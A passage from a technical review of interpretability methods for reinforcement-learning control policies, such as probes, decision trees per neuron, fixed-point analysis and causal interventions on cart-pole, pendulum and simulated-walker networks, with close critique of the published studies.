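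The first half of that conclusion is weak. The gap between 2.75 and 3.13 is small next to standard deviations of 1.96 and 1.7. The distance can also be zero for networks that have little in common. This happens even if every unit correlates with its best match at only 0.3, as long as no two units have the same best match, because allowing units to share partners then doesn't change the matching. Even a perfect match between two units wouldn't show which physical variable they represent, if any.

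### A formula for the whole policy

Another approach is to ignore the hidden units and look for a short formula that reproduces the policy's output. Dutta, Wang and colleagues (2023) do this in *S-REINFORCE* while the network is still learning. They use REINFORCE to train a network with a hidden layer of 128 units. From episode 400 onwards, they fit a formula every ten episodes, using the states in the latest episode and the probabilities that the network gave to the actions it took.

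The fitting method is symbolic regression by genetic programming. It starts with a population of 2,000 candidate formulas built from the state variables, constants and a few operations, such as addition, multiplication and cosine. It keeps the formulas that fit best and recombines or alters them to make the next generation. Between episodes 500 and 1,800, the best formula also chooses the actions in every tenth episode. The algorithm reweights those actions by their probability under the network, so the network can still learn from them.

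After 2,000 episodes, the cart-pole formula was

probability of pushing left = 0.52 − 2θ − 0.595ω
probability of pushing right = 0.48 + 2θ + 0.595ω

where θ is the pole's angle in radians and ω its angular velocity, both positive to the right. Cart position and cart velocity have dropped out. In a few states, the formula gives:

| Pole | Probability of pushing right |
|---|---|
| Upright and still | 0.48 |
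| Leaning 3° right, still | 0.58 |
| Upright, tipping right at 30° per second | 0.79 |
| Leaning 3° right, returning at 10° per second | 0.48 |
| Leaning 10° right, tipping further at 60° per second | 1.45 |

In the fourth row, the lean and the return swing cancel almost exactly. The formula weights angle about 3.4 times as heavily as angular velocity, close to the ratio of 3 in the invented policy A. The value in the last row isn't a possible probability, and the corresponding probability of pushing left is −0.45. Dutta and colleagues reset negative probabilities to 0.5. The network's own output layer cannot produce a negative probability, so the formula and the network must differ in such states.

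### What a missing variable can show

As with the two invented policies, a linear probe would very likely recover cart position whether or not it affected the push. The formula, however, is fitted to the push probabilities, so if cart position had a large effect on them in the fitting data, a formula without it should fit noticeably worse. The absence of cart position from the formula is therefore evidence that the policy makes little use of it.

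Taken at face value, the formula gives a policy that balances the pole but does nothing to bring the cart back after a shove. Anderson's policy did correct the cart's position, and the difference may come from episode length. His trials ended only at failure or at the end of the run, so a slowly drifting cart would eventually have hit the end of the track. Episodes in Dutta and colleagues' version last at most 200 steps, or four seconds, and a cart can drift for that long without reaching the end. The algorithms also differ, so episode length is only a plausible explanation.

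The network may still use a variable that the formula lacks, because each fit covers only one episode, and the cart may not have moved far in it. Suppose the network's probability of pushing right falls by 0.05 for every unit the cart moves away from the middle. If the cart stays within 0.2 units of the middle, the effect is at most 0.01, and the fitting method can easily drop it, especially since it penalizes long formulas. At 2 units, the same effect is 0.1, which could matter a lot.

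Cart velocity v might be missing for another reason, which is that it tends to change in the opposite direction to the pole's angular velocity ω. By the equations of motion that Anderson lists, one push of 10 newtons to the right adds about 0.20 metres per second to v and subtracts about 0.29 radians per second from ω. If the network's probability actually contains the terms 0.7ω + 0.16v, and v stays near −0.67ω during the episode, those terms add up to about 0.59ω, and a formula with ω alone fits almost as well. Starting the cart and pole moving in the same direction would separate the two explanations.

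Dutta and colleagues also printed only the best-performing formula from five random seeds. The other four formulas might have included cart position or weighted the pole's angle differently. Across all five seeds, the method averaged 198 out of a possible 200, compared with 189 for plain REINFORCE.

High reward is weak evidence that a simple model matches a network. In *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020) trained a cart-pole network with 38,531 parameters that earned the maximum reward of 200 in all 100 test episodes. They fitted decision trees to about 148,000 of the network's choices. One tree with only three yes-or-no questions, each comparing one variable with a threshold, also averaged 200.

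Dahlin and colleagues also compared the trees' choices with the network's on a grid of states covering the whole track and the full 12 degrees of lean on each side. Some of their "soft" trees, in which each branch weighs all four variables together, agreed with the network more often than the simple threshold trees did. The threshold trees must therefore have disagreed with the network in some states, yet nearly all of them earned full reward. Episodes start almost upright near the middle of the track, and a good controller rarely visits much of the grid, so disagreements in those states don't lower the reward. In one soft tree, the first branch gave pole angle the most weight, but the network may combine the variables differently.

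### The missing intervention

A more direct test would change the network's internal signal for pole angle. A researcher could fit probes for the four state variables to a hidden layer, then shift the activations so that the angle reading rises by 2 degrees and the other three stay the same. If the network uses that signal, the push probabilities should change about as much as they do when the pole itself leans 2 degrees further. Repeating the test while shifting fewer and fewer neurons would show whether changing one neuron is enough.

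No published study seems to do this with a policy trained on standard cart-pole, although a thesis or little-read workshop paper might. *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Huang and Zuo, 2025) matches single neurons to logical combinations of state ranges, but it studies Blackjack and a lunar-landing task, and it tests its labels by changing the input state rather than the neurons. Researchers have examined single neurons more closely in pendulum policies, but it is still unknown whether a hidden layer trained on cart-pole represents pole angle in one neuron or many.

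## Single neurons in pendulum and simulated-walker policies

One way to get a policy whose neurons have known meanings is to assign some of those meanings before training. Lechner, Hasani and Grosu did this in *Neuronal Circuit Policies* (2018) with a circuit from the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons.

### A worm's touch reflex balances a pole

In the worm, the circuit produces a reflex that makes the animal crawl forwards or backwards when something touches it. Lechner and colleagues kept the circuit's wiring and trained it to balance an inverted pendulum, in their version a pole hinged to a cart. Training changed only the properties of the neurons and the strengths of their connections. They used random search instead of a policy gradient, changing the parameters at random and keeping a change if the estimated reward improved.

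The circuit has four sensory neurons, two for each input variable, with one for positive values and one for negative values. PLM and AVM receive the pole's angle, and ALM and PVD receive the cart's position. A sensory neuron's potential rises linearly with its input, from −70 millivolts at rest to −20 when fully active. If the cart is halfway to its positive limit, ALM is at −45 millivolts and PVD stays at −70. The sensory encoding is localized only because the designers assigned it, so a researcher who found a cart-position neuron in this network would learn nothing about what training produces.

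Velocity entered the circuit in the same way in other tasks. In a second cart-pole task, ALM and PVD received the pole's angular velocity instead of the cart's position, and in a task with an underpowered car they received the car's velocity. The inverted-pendulum circuit received no velocity at all. A policy that pushes only in proportion to the lean would leave a frictionless pole swinging from side to side, so the circuit probably gets something like angular velocity from changes in the angle. Its neurons react at different speeds, so the difference between a fast neuron and a slow one could provide this signal, because it is large when the angle is changing quickly. Lechner and colleagues noticed that one neuron, PVC, followed fast wobbles while the motor neurons changed more slowly, but they didn't check whether any neuron tracked velocity.

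A version of the circuit that received the angle and angular velocity kept the pole up but let the cart drift slowly towards one end of the track. To stop the drift, they added the cart's position as an input and raised the reward by up to 20% for staying near the middle. This nearly demonstrates that the new circuit regulates position, but they changed the input and the reward together and did not report pushing the cart to see whether it came back.

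Two command neurons, AVA and AVB, drive the motor neurons that push the cart. The worm backs up if AVA is more active and moves forwards if AVB is. Lechner and colleagues plotted every neuron's activity during one successful balancing episode and found two groups that opposed each other in a similar way. AVM, AVD, AVA and the motor group REV kept the pole from falling to the left, while PLM, PVC, AVB and the motor group FWD kept it from falling to the right.

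They called this surprising, but some of it follows from the design, because positive and negative angles enter through separate neurons and the two motor groups push in opposite directions. The underpowered car is better evidence that training matters, because with the same wiring, AVA and AVB were not fully opposed, and AVM worked with AVB instead of AVA.

The plots also don't show how strongly each neuron responds. Lechner and colleagues scaled each neuron's potential separately, so that its highest value became 1 and its lowest became −1. A neuron whose potential varies by 1 millivolt therefore looks as active as one whose potential varies by 50. They reported no run with AVA or any other neuron silenced, so it is unclear how much each neuron contributes to balancing.

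### A decision tree for every neuron

Hasani also worked on the study by Wang and colleagues, who looked for the meanings of neurons after training the policy. They first ran the trained policy and recorded the true state and every neuron's activation at each step. For a pendulum, they recorded 100 episodes of up to 100 steps.

They then fit one decision tree per neuron to predict its activation from the angle and angular velocity. The tree applies yes-or-no tests, such as whether the angular velocity is above 0.44 radians per second. Each route through the tree, called a decision path, leads to one region of states and one predicted activation, and can be written as a rule such as "angular velocity above 0.44 and angle above 1.44". Finally, they train a second tree to predict the path from the activation, so that someone who can see only the neuron can guess which rule applies.

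The trees are at most three splits deep, and each region must contain at least 10% of the recorded steps, so a neuron that responds only to a rare event can't have a separate region for that event.

Wang and colleagues compute three main scores from the trees. The variance score measures how much a neuron's activation varies within a region, relative to the neuron's range. They average it over regions and neurons, and a lower average is better.

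The second score is the mutual information gap introduced earlier. Mutual information is the amount, in bits, by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For each decision path,

gap = (information from the best neuron − information from the runner-up) / entropy of the path

where the entropy is the initial uncertainty about whether the path applies. The score is the average over all paths. Suppose a path applies half of the time, so its entropy is 1 bit. If the best neuron provides 0.8 bits about it and the runner-up 0.3, the gap is 0.5.

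But rules often overlap. A neuron that responds to "angle above 0.27" inevitably carries some information about "angle above −0.07" too. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract the information that the runner-up would have anyway because its own best-matching path overlaps with the one in question. If the overlap is worth 0.2 bits, the runner-up counts for only 0.1, and the gap rises to 0.7. They couldn't compute this correction exactly, so they used a lower bound on what remains for the runner-up, which makes the reported gaps too wide, if anything.

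Modularity measures whether each neuron concentrates on one path:

modularity = 1 − (average squared information about the other paths) / (squared information about the best path)

A neuron with 0.8 bits of information about its best path and 0.2 bits about every other path scores 1 − 0.04/0.64 = 0.94. A neuron can therefore get a nearly perfect score despite a fair amount of mixing.

The paths in these formulas come from trees fitted to the neurons themselves, so a high score means that the neurons divide up the states differently from one another, but not that one neuron carries the angle and another the velocity. Each question in a tree concerns a single variable, which makes some codes look simpler than others. If a neuron carries the torque as a weighted sum of angle and velocity, as in the earlier example, its activation changes along a diagonal. A tree can only approximate that with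 a staircase, so the neuron would look complicated.

### Six small networks on the pendulum

Wang and colleagues trained six kinds of network on the pendulum, with five random seeds each, and examined a layer of four neurons or recurrent cells in each network. The six kinds were feedforward networks, GRUs, LSTMs, ODE-RNNs, CfCs and neural circuit policies (NCPs). The state of an ODE-RNN follows a learned differential equation between observations, and a CfC replaces the equation with a formula that is quicker to compute. An NCP is derived from the worm circuit and has sparsely wired layers of sensory neurons, interneurons, command neurons and motor neurons.

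Training with PPO stopped once a network reached an episode reward of −500. A pendulum hanging straight down for fifty steps would receive about the same total reward, so these policies were not highly optimized.

| Network | Variance (lower is better) | Mutual information gap | Modularity | Path accuracy | Episode reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 0.024 | 0.301 | 0.941 | 0.30 | −489 |
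| GRU | 0.033 | 0.276 | 0.910 | 0.25 | −560 |
| LSTM | 0.022 | 0.230 | 0.936 | 0.24 | −468 |
| ODE-RNN | 0.029 | 0.306 | 0.938 | 0.30 | −534 |
| CfC | 0.027 | 0.289 | 0.907 | 0.25 | −489 |
| NCP | 0.024 | 0.365 | 0.955 | 0.47 | −557 |

The NCP has the widest gap and the highest modularity, and Wang and colleagues conclude that it is the most interpretable. But when they required each region to hold 20% of the steps instead of 10%, the feedforward network had a wider gap than the NCP (0.380 against 0.343). In a separate check of the tree settings, they also list a modularity of 0.955 for the GRU at what appear to be the original settings, which would match the NCP's.

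Path accuracy deserves more attention than the three main scores. It is the share of rules guessed from a neuron's activation that are true of the state. Every network scored below 50%, the accuracy expected from random guessing on a rule that splits the steps evenly. Many different states can produce the same activation, so a tree may predict a neuron's activation well from the state even when the activation predicts the state poorly.

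Wang and colleagues also print a set of trees for each architecture, which bear more directly on whether the encoding is localized. In the NCP, the tree for neuron 0 splits only on angular velocity (at 0.33 radians per second), and the tree for neuron 1 splits only on angle. This is the study's closest result to one neuron per variable. In the GRU, LSTM and ODE-RNN, every neuron's tree uses both variables.

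All four of the CfC's trees use only the angle. The neurons almost certainly encode more than that, because a policy has to respond to velocity to bring a frictionless pendulum to rest. Velocity probably changes the activations within each region, but too little for such a small tree to capture.

The study's main pendulum example is neuron 3 of the NCP. If the rod turns in the negative direction faster than 0.33 radians per second (19 degrees per second), the tree predicts the same activation at any angle. It predicts another single value when the rod is nearly still. But when the rod turns in the positive direction faster than 0.44 radians per second, the prediction depends on where the rod is:

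| Position while turning in the positive direction | Motion |
|---|---|
| More than 75° short of upright | Rising |
| From 75° short of upright to 83° past it | Passing over the top |
| More than 83° past upright | Falling |

Wang and colleagues call these regions strategies and describe the middle one as stabilizing the rod around upright. But the middle region covers 158 degrees, nearly half of the circle. In much of it the rod is closer to horizontal than to vertical, so "stabilizing" is a loose description.

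### HalfCheetah and other walkers

Recent studies of simulated walkers have mostly not examined single neurons. In *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (2026), Yasui, Matsuki and Sato trained a HalfCheetah policy with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. They grouped 5,000 recorded body states into clusters, choosing the number of clusters that made the next cluster easiest to predict from the current one. This gave ten phases that recur in a roughly regular order. For each phase, they approximated the policy's torques as a sum of curves, one for each state variable.

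Yasui and colleagues conclude that the policy has internally acquired a phase structure. But they clustered states and modelled actions without using the hidden neurons' activations, so their evidence is about the body's motion. A body driven by a fixed rhythm of torques would also go through recurring phases. The results describe the gait but don't establish that any neuron or group of neurons represents its phase.

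In *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026) examine the hidden states of recurrent policies on a stabilization task and two humanoids instead of HalfCheetah. They argue that a policy's memory should carry the co-state, which measures how much the best achievable future cost would change if each state variable changed slightly. When choosing an action, knowing how much a lean adds to future cost can matter more than knowing its exact angle.

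Leeftink and colleagues computed the optimal co-states for the stabilization task and looked for them in the hidden states. In a linear system with quadratic costs, the co-state is a weighted sum of the state variables, so a probe that can recover the state from a layer can also recover the co-state. The researchers therefore counted only co-state information that could not be linearly predicted from the state. After training on reward alone, most hidden states contained no such information, but nearly all did when training also rewarded a match with the critic's gradient.

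Other recent work is less closely related. *Reconstruction vs. Prediction Pre-Training of Discrete Video Representations for Continuous Control* (2026) uses linear probes on a video encoder, rather than a policy, to predict 24 numbers for a body's orientations, velocities and height. Jiang and colleagues found one neuron in a lunar-lander policy that responds when both legs touch the ground and another that responds at high altitude or high speed.

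The most detailed neuron-level results for HalfCheetah still come from Wang and colleagues, who examined ten neurons in each of their six kinds of network. The NCP again had the largest mutual information gap, at 0.216, compared with 0.145 to 0.188 for the others. Path accuracy ranged from 0.48 to 0.59.

The printed trees for the feedforward network suggest that its neurons mix many variables, since each of the ten trees uses four to six of the 17 state variables. Forward velocity, which the reward depends on, appears in none of the trees. The network may still use it, because a tree uses the variables that explain the most variation in a neuron's activation, and a runner at a steady gait changes its speed much less than its joint angles.

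Wang and colleagues also tried their method on a Decision Transformer, a larger network that learns to choose actions from recorded runs. They examined 128 neurons in a version that scored about 10,000 on HalfCheetah. The mutual information gap was 0.167. Ten principal components accounted for 82% of the variance in the neurons' activity, which was therefore much simpler than 128 separate signals.

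Wang and colleagues examine two command neurons of the NCP more closely. Neuron 7's activation rises and falls with the stride, and its decision tree uses the angle of the back thigh and the velocity of the front shin to separate the ground phase from the air phase. They say neuron 3 responds to failures, with one range of its activation corresponding to touching down too early and another to flipping forward. To check this, they averaged the reward for forward progress over the four steps after neuron 3 entered each range.

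| Range of neuron 3's activation | 1 step later | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Early touchdown" | 5.41 | 5.41 | 6.05 | 6.73 |
| All other steps | 6.24 | 6.23 | 6.03 | 5.81 |
| "Forward flip" | 7.15 | 6.43 | 5.39 | 5.00 |
| All other steps | 5.36 | 5.79 | 6.43 | 6.66 |

They interpret the low reward after an early touchdown as a sign of braking. After a forward flip, the reward is high and then low, which they attribute to the body being thrown forward and then landing badly.

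The frequency of these supposed failures can be calculated from the same numbers, because the average reward over all steps must be the same whether one looks one step ahead or four. For the averages to match, neuron 3 must have been in the "forward flip" range about 38% of the time and in the "early touchdown" range about 24% of the time, with an overall average reward of 6.03 per step. At that average the policy was running about as well as the best networks in the study, so it is hard to believe that it was failing for more than half of the run. More likely, both ranges include ordinary parts of the stride. Forward progress rises and falls within every stride, so almost any neuron that follows the gait would produce a pattern like the one in the table.

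Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of single neurons in Walker2D or in Hopper, its one-legged relative.

### Does the neuron's activity matter?

A decision tree based on angle and velocity shows when a neuron is active, but not whether that activity affects the torque. A neuron with outgoing weights of zero may have an equally simple tree. The unit that Anderson plotted in his cart-pole policy was similar. It had a recognizable response but hardly influenced the push on the cart.

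Wang and colleagues removed neurons one at a time from an NCP that steers a car from camera images, but did not report doing so for their pendulum or HalfCheetah policies. They had trained the driving NCP by imitation instead of reinforcement learning. From the trees, they suspected that three of its eight command neurons were unimportant. Two responded mostly to the car's speed, which matters little for staying in lane, and the third had no clear relation to any state variable.

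With any one of these three neurons removed, the car still completed at least 97% of its route, but with any one of the other five removed, it completed only 3% to 29%. A random pick of three neurons from the eight would have a 1 in 56 chance of being right, so the trees were useful here. But the test covers a single network, and the choice also relied on knowing that speed matters little for lane keeping. A crash after removing a neuron also doesn't confirm the neuron's label, since many different faults can put a car off the road.

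A neuron can also be important when its responses suggest otherwise. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a Pong policy with only three active neurons in one layer. One of them responds almost identically for moving up, moving down and staying put, yet ablating it reduced the score from 19.4 to 7.4. The paper's explanation is that this neuron mainly helps the critic estimate future reward. But the critic doesn't choose actions after training, so the neuron must also affect the policy's output, probably in combination with the other two.

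Researchers can also force a neuron to be active rather than remove it. Li, Peng and colleagues did this in *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection* (2022) with several simulated robots, including the four-legged Ant and the two-legged Cassie. For each quantity of interest, such as turning rate or height, they picked the neuron whose activity had the most similar frequencies over time. They then fixed that neuron at a chosen value while the policy ran. Ant began to spin when they activated the neuron matched to its turning rate. Cassie had been trained only to move forward, but they could make it crouch, or do a backflip by activating several neurons at once.

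The matching step is weak evidence about encoding. It always selects one neuron per quantity, even if fifty neurons encode the quantity together. It also ignores timing within the stride, so signals for the left and right knees could match equally well. The stimulation is much better evidence because it tests how the body moves when the neuron's activity is changed. It indicates that the neuron can influence Ant's turning. To find out whether the policy regulates turning, Li and colleagues would have to twist the body off course and see whether the policy turns it back.

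## A recurrent pendulum policy that sees only the angle

The worm circuit balanced a pole without receiving velocity as an input, but Lechner and colleagues did not check whether a velocity signal had formed inside it. In *Learning Dynamics and Geometry in Recurrent Neural Controllers*, Huang, Singh and Rajan (2024) deliberately withheld velocity and tracked how their network changed internally as it learned.

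The recurrent policies were trained to hold the Gym pendulum upright. One group received only the rod's angle, leaving angular velocity unmeasured. The other group received both. Each policy had 64 recurrent neurons with tanh activations, followed by a feedforward layer of 64 neurons that chose the torque. Training lasted 100 gradient updates of 1,024 simulation steps each, or 102,400 steps in total, slightly more than Rudin and colleagues' robots collected for a single update.

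In both groups, training sharpened the boundary between states where the policy pushes one way and states where it pushes the other. The boundary was sharper in the group that received velocity, and that group also learned to apply almost no torque when the rod was moving fast. Huang and colleagues did not report probing the angle-only networks for velocity, so their study doesn't show how those networks represent it.

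### A ring that follows the angle

Huang and colleagues applied PCA to the recurrent activity of the angle-only policies and coloured each point by the rod's angle at that moment. During training, the activity settled into a ring, and one trip around the ring corresponded to one full turn of the rod around its pivot.

A ring suits an angle because 359 degrees and 1 degree are nearly the same position. If a single neuron's activation rose steadily with the angle, it would have to drop suddenly somewhere on the circle. The cosine and sine together represent the angle without this jump. The same problem affects probes. If the rod spends equal time at all angles and a layer encodes the cosine and sine perfectly, a linear probe for the raw angle between −180 and 180 degrees has an R² of only 0.61, while probes for the cosine and sine have an R² of 1.

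The ring doesn't show whether the encoding is localized. PCA would produce the same ring from two neurons that output the cosine and sine of the angle or from 64 neurons that each respond most strongly at a different angle. Ablating one neuron at a time could distinguish these cases, but Huang and colleagues reported no ablations.

Some of the ring may also come from the input, because the standard Gym pendulum reports its angle as a cosine and sine, which already trace a circle. The ring became clearer with training, so the input probably doesn't explain all of it. But the inputs also changed during training, because an early policy moves the rod differently from a late one. Replaying one fixed sequence of angles to the network before and after training would remove this difference in inputs.

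### Fixed points and memory times

The recurrent part of the policy follows the rule

h(now) = tanh(W_h × h(previous) + W_x × observation + b)

where h is the list of 64 activations, W_h holds the weights between recurrent neurons, W_x holds the weights from the input, and b is a list of constants. The usual search for fixed points, which David Sussillo and Omri Barak described in 2013, holds the observation constant, starts from many states and adjusts each one by gradient descent until the distance between it and the next state shrinks to zero.

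A network's state may move towards a fixed point or away from it. For example, a single neuron with h(now) = tanh(2 × h(previous)) has fixed points at 0 and at about 0.96 and −0.96. Near 0 the curve has a slope of 2, so a deviation of 0.01 grows to about 0.02 after one step, and the fixed point is unstable. Near 0.96 the slope is about 0.17, so the same deviation shrinks to about 0.0017, and the fixed point is stable.

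With 64 neurons, the slope becomes a matrix, called the Jacobian. The entry for neuron j's effect on neuron i is the weight from j to i multiplied by (1 − h_i²), the slope of neuron i's tanh curve. Replacing the full rule with this matrix near a fixed point is called linearization. The matrix has directions, called eigenvectors, along which each step multiplies a small deviation by a number λ, the eigenvalue. The fixed point is stable if every eigenvalue has a size below 1 and unstable if any has a size above 1.

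An eigenvalue below 1 also gives a memory time:

τ = |1 / ln|λ||

For λ = 0.9, ln 0.9 is −0.105, so τ is 9.5 steps, or just under half a second in the pendulum task. After that time, 37% of a deviation remains. For λ = 0.99, τ is about 100 steps.

In the angle-only policies, a stable fixed point appeared early in training and moved until it reached the part of the ring that corresponds to an upright rod. An unstable fixed point appeared later, at the part that corresponds to a rod hanging straight down. As Huang and colleagues noted, this reverses the pendulum's physics, since an unpowered pendulum is stable when hanging and unstable when upright.

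The five longest memory times rose and then fell. The paper calls this pattern "explore then compress" and suggests that the network first collects information over longer periods, then keeps only what the task requires. The later fall could instead come from saturation. If training pushes the neurons towards the flat ends of the tanh curve, the factor (1 − h²) shrinks, and the eigenvalues at the fixed point tend to shrink with it, which shortens the memory times.

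Across five random seeds, the fixed point's distance from its final position correlated with the remaining reward, meaning the final reward minus the current one. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because both quantities are zero at the end of training by definition. Almost anything that changes steadily during training would therefore correlate with the remaining reward.

### What the stable point marks

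Even so, a stable internal state at the goal may be a sign that the policy regulates a variable. An angle probe treats every part of the ring alike, so it could score equally well on a policy that holds the rod upright and one that holds it 10 degrees to the right. Fixed points would distinguish the two if each policy's internal state tends to return to the angle that the policy maintains.

Huang and colleagues' paper does not specify which observation they held constant, and how much the result means depends on this. If they used an observation of an upright rod to find the first fixed point and of a hanging rod to find the second, any network whose activity follows the angle would put the fixed points at those places on the ring. If they used the same observation for both, the network's own dynamics must favour the upright state, which is a more interesting result. A longer version of the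 paper does not seem to be available. They presented related work that same August at InterpPol, a workshop on interpretable policies, but its *Call for Papers* (2024) ruled out proceedings.

A recurrent policy can have a stable internal state and still fail to regulate the system it controls. Ger and Barak (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, trained a recurrent network of 100 neurons to bring a sliding mass to rest at a target. The network received the mass's position but not its velocity. It first learned to push against the position error, using almost no memory. If the push is −0.04 times the position, the eigenvalues of the network and mass together have a magnitude of 1.02, so the swings grow by 2% per step and nearly triple over a 50-step episode. The network on its own still looks stable, because it settles at once when the position is constant.

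Progress then stalled until the network could infer velocity. At that point the eigenvalues of the combined system fell below 1, and the mass began to settle at the target. Ger and Barak conclude that one has to follow the eigenvalues of the network and its environment together. Their result is also good evidence that the network used velocity, which was not among its inputs, since no push based on the current position alone can bring this mass to rest.

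A simpler explanation for Huang and colleagues' stable fixed point is that the network's activity settles in the state it occupies most often. A good pendulum policy swings the rod up and then keeps it nearly upright for the rest of the episode, so nearly upright angles dominate the training data. Training may therefore make the network's activity especially steady at those angles. Better policies also keep the rod upright for longer, which would explain why the fixed point approached the upright position as reward rose.

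Moving the target angle alone wouldn't be enough to test this, because a successful policy would spend most of its time at the new target too. The experimenter also has to make the most common angle different from the target. One could train some policies to hold the rod upright and others to hold it 10 degrees to the right. With Gym's default settings, the second task takes a steady torque of about 0.87 newton-metres, well within the limit of 2. In both groups, the simulator would clamp the rod at 60 degrees to the left for 60% of every episode and give no reward during that time.

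After training, the experimenter would look for stable fixed points under the same constant observation in every network. The explanations predict different locations:

| What the stable point marks | Target upright | Target 10° right |
|---|---|---|
| The angle that the policy regulates | Upright | 10° right |
| The most common angle | 60° left | 60° left |
| The balance point of the unpowered rod | Upright | Upright |

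Repeating the search with several constant observations would test a fourth possibility, that the fixed point follows whatever angle the network receives. This test needs no retraining, so it would be sensible to do it first. If the stable point did follow the target, the experimenter could shift the internal state slightly along the ring and see whether the torque changes as it does when the rod moves. If it does, that would show that the policy uses the ring, but a disturbance test would still be needed to show that it regulates the angle.

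In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried interventions of this kind on other tasks, using recurrent policies that repeat the same maze or video-game level and keep their memory between attempts. The internal state settled into a closed loop and returned to it after they disturbed either the network or the environment. They then copied a settled internal state into a policy at the start of a maze, keeping only the directions that best matched its behaviour and randomizing the rest. The policy typically settled on its best route after about 50 steps instead of 250. This advantage vanished when they instead randomized only the matching directions. They leave open whether policies for continuous control settle at fixed points rather than loops.

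Fixed points also appear in walking controllers. In *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots*, Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2023) found more fixed points with unstable directions in fragile controllers than in robust ones.

### Fitting a linear model to behaviour

Fixed-point analysis makes a network linear near one state. In March 2026, Redman (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Model Behavior via Koopman with Control*, instead fitted one linear model to an agent's whole range of behaviour. A Koopman operator describes a nonlinear system by how functions of its state change over time. These changes follow a linear rule even when the state itself does not, although an exact description may need infinitely many functions. Redman approximated it by stacking delayed copies of the state variables into a long list z and fitting

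z(next) = A × z + B × action

to recorded states and actions. He then computed two measures. The first is the size of A's largest eigenvalue, which indicates whether motion grows (above 1), persists (at 1) or dies away (below 1). The second is controllability, the share of independent directions in z that a sequence of actions can reach according to the fitted model.

Redman independently trained 25 agents for each combination of task and training method, using three tasks and two methods, PPO and the simpler policy-gradient method A2C. The tasks were cart-pole, LunarLander and Acrobot, in which the agent has to swing the end of a two-link arm above a line. Controllability generally rose as agents improved, but the eigenvalue needed a different interpretation for each task.

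| Task | Training epochs | Largest eigenvalue in the better agents | Redman's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 1,000 | Closer to 1 | Steadier balancing |
| Acrobot | 10,000 | Smaller | More transient motion, to fling the arm upwards |
| LunarLander | 50,000 | Smaller | Steadier descent |

The most useful result came from the cart-pole agents trained with A2C. Their reward hardly changed in the first 1,000 epochs, but late in that period the largest eigenvalue was falling and controllability was rising. Redman trained agents for another 1,000 epochs, and by epoch 1,600 their reward had improved greatly. He suggests that the two measures can show progress before the reward improves. The evidence so far comes from one task and one training method, and a simpler statistic, such as the spread of pole angles, might have shown the same progress just as early.

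The fitted matrices are also harder to interpret than the equation suggests. The physics of cart-pole doesn't change during training, so a change in A must come from the states the agent visits or from how its actions depend on them. Suppose the true rule is x(next) = 1.1x + u and a policy always chooses u = −0.3x. Every recorded step then satisfies x(next) = 0.8x. A = 1.1 with B = 1 fits the data perfectly, but so does A = 0.8 with B = 0. The first model describes an unstable system that the actions can control, while the second describes a stable system that the actions don't affect. A and B are easier to separate when the agent chooses actions partly at random, but that randomness usually shrinks during training.

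Redman fitted behaviour rather than activations, so the study gives no evidence on whether pole angle is encoded by individual neurons or by groups of them. The largest eigenvalue also doesn't show which variable an agent regulates, because it describes the whole system and can improve when the agent steadies the pole, the cart or both.

The same kind of model can describe a network's internal activity. The method in Huang and Rajan's *InputDSA* (2026) separates a system's own dynamics from the effects of its inputs before comparing it with another system. Mai and Clarke (2026), in *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA*, applied it to agents on tasks that include Hopper, Walker2D and a simulated swimmer. Each agent had a recurrent network with fixed weights, called a reservoir, and a trained policy that read the reservoir's activations. Of 100 agents, the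 ten best had similar internal dynamics even when their reservoirs were wired differently, while the dynamics of the ten worst varied widely.

They conclude that the task forces successful networks towards similar dynamics. But training never changed the reservoirs' weights, so the similarity must come from successful agents moving in similar ways and feeding their reservoirs similar observations. Each reservoir also had only one training run, so the effect of its wiring can't be separated from luck in training. As with the pendulum's stable point, activity that looks like a learned solution may partly reflect where the body spends its time.

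## Pendulum energy that can be decoded but is not used

A pendulum's energy combines its angle and angular velocity into one number, which stays constant while the rod swings without friction or torque. *The Objective Decides* (Liao and Cao, 2026) tested whether networks use this energy when a linear probe can decode it. The networks receive the angle and angular velocity and predict their values one time step (0.02 seconds) later. They do not control the pendulum or earn a reward. The same test would work on a policy, with the chosen torque in place of the predicted state.

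For a pendulum of unit mass and length,

energy = ½ω² + g cos θ

where θ is the angle from upright, ω is the angular velocity and g is the acceleration of gravity.

### Replacing one state's energy with another's

Liao and Cao train a network, freeze its weights and fit a linear probe that predicts energy from a hidden layer's activations h. The probe's weights, rescaled to length 1, form a direction û. The dot product û · h is the layer's energy reading.

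They then pick two states, a target s and a donor s′. They keep the target's activations, except that they replace its energy reading with the donor's:

h(new) = h(s) + û × (û · h(s′) − û · h(s))

Suppose a layer has two neurons and û = (0.6, 0.8). The target's activations are (2, 1), which give a reading of 2, and the donor's are (9, 2), which give a reading of 7. The readings differ by 5, so adding 5û = (3, 4) to the target's activations gives the new activations, (5, 5). These have the donor's reading of 7 and keep the target's activity at right angles to û.

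The rest of the network then runs forward once from the new activations, and Liao and Cao record how much one number in the output changes. They repeat this for many pairs of states and compute the transfer correlation:

τ = correlation between (change in output) and (donor's energy − target's energy)

The output follows the energy that the experimenter put in if τ is near 1, while Liao and Cao conclude from a τ near 0 that the network does not use that energy. They also report the slope, which is the average change in output per unit of energy difference.

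Researchers call this kind of swap an interchange intervention, and *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) credits it to Geiger and colleagues (2020). As controls, Liao and Cao make the same swap along a random direction and along a direction from a probe fitted to shuffled energies. They accept a result only if τ is near zero for both controls.

### The pendulum result

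The probe recovered energy with an R² of 1.00. Liao and Cao then measured how the swap affected the network's own prediction and the output of a head, a small extra network trained to compute a chosen quantity from the frozen activations. This head computed the pendulum's turning point, the largest angle it reaches before swinging back, which depends only on energy.

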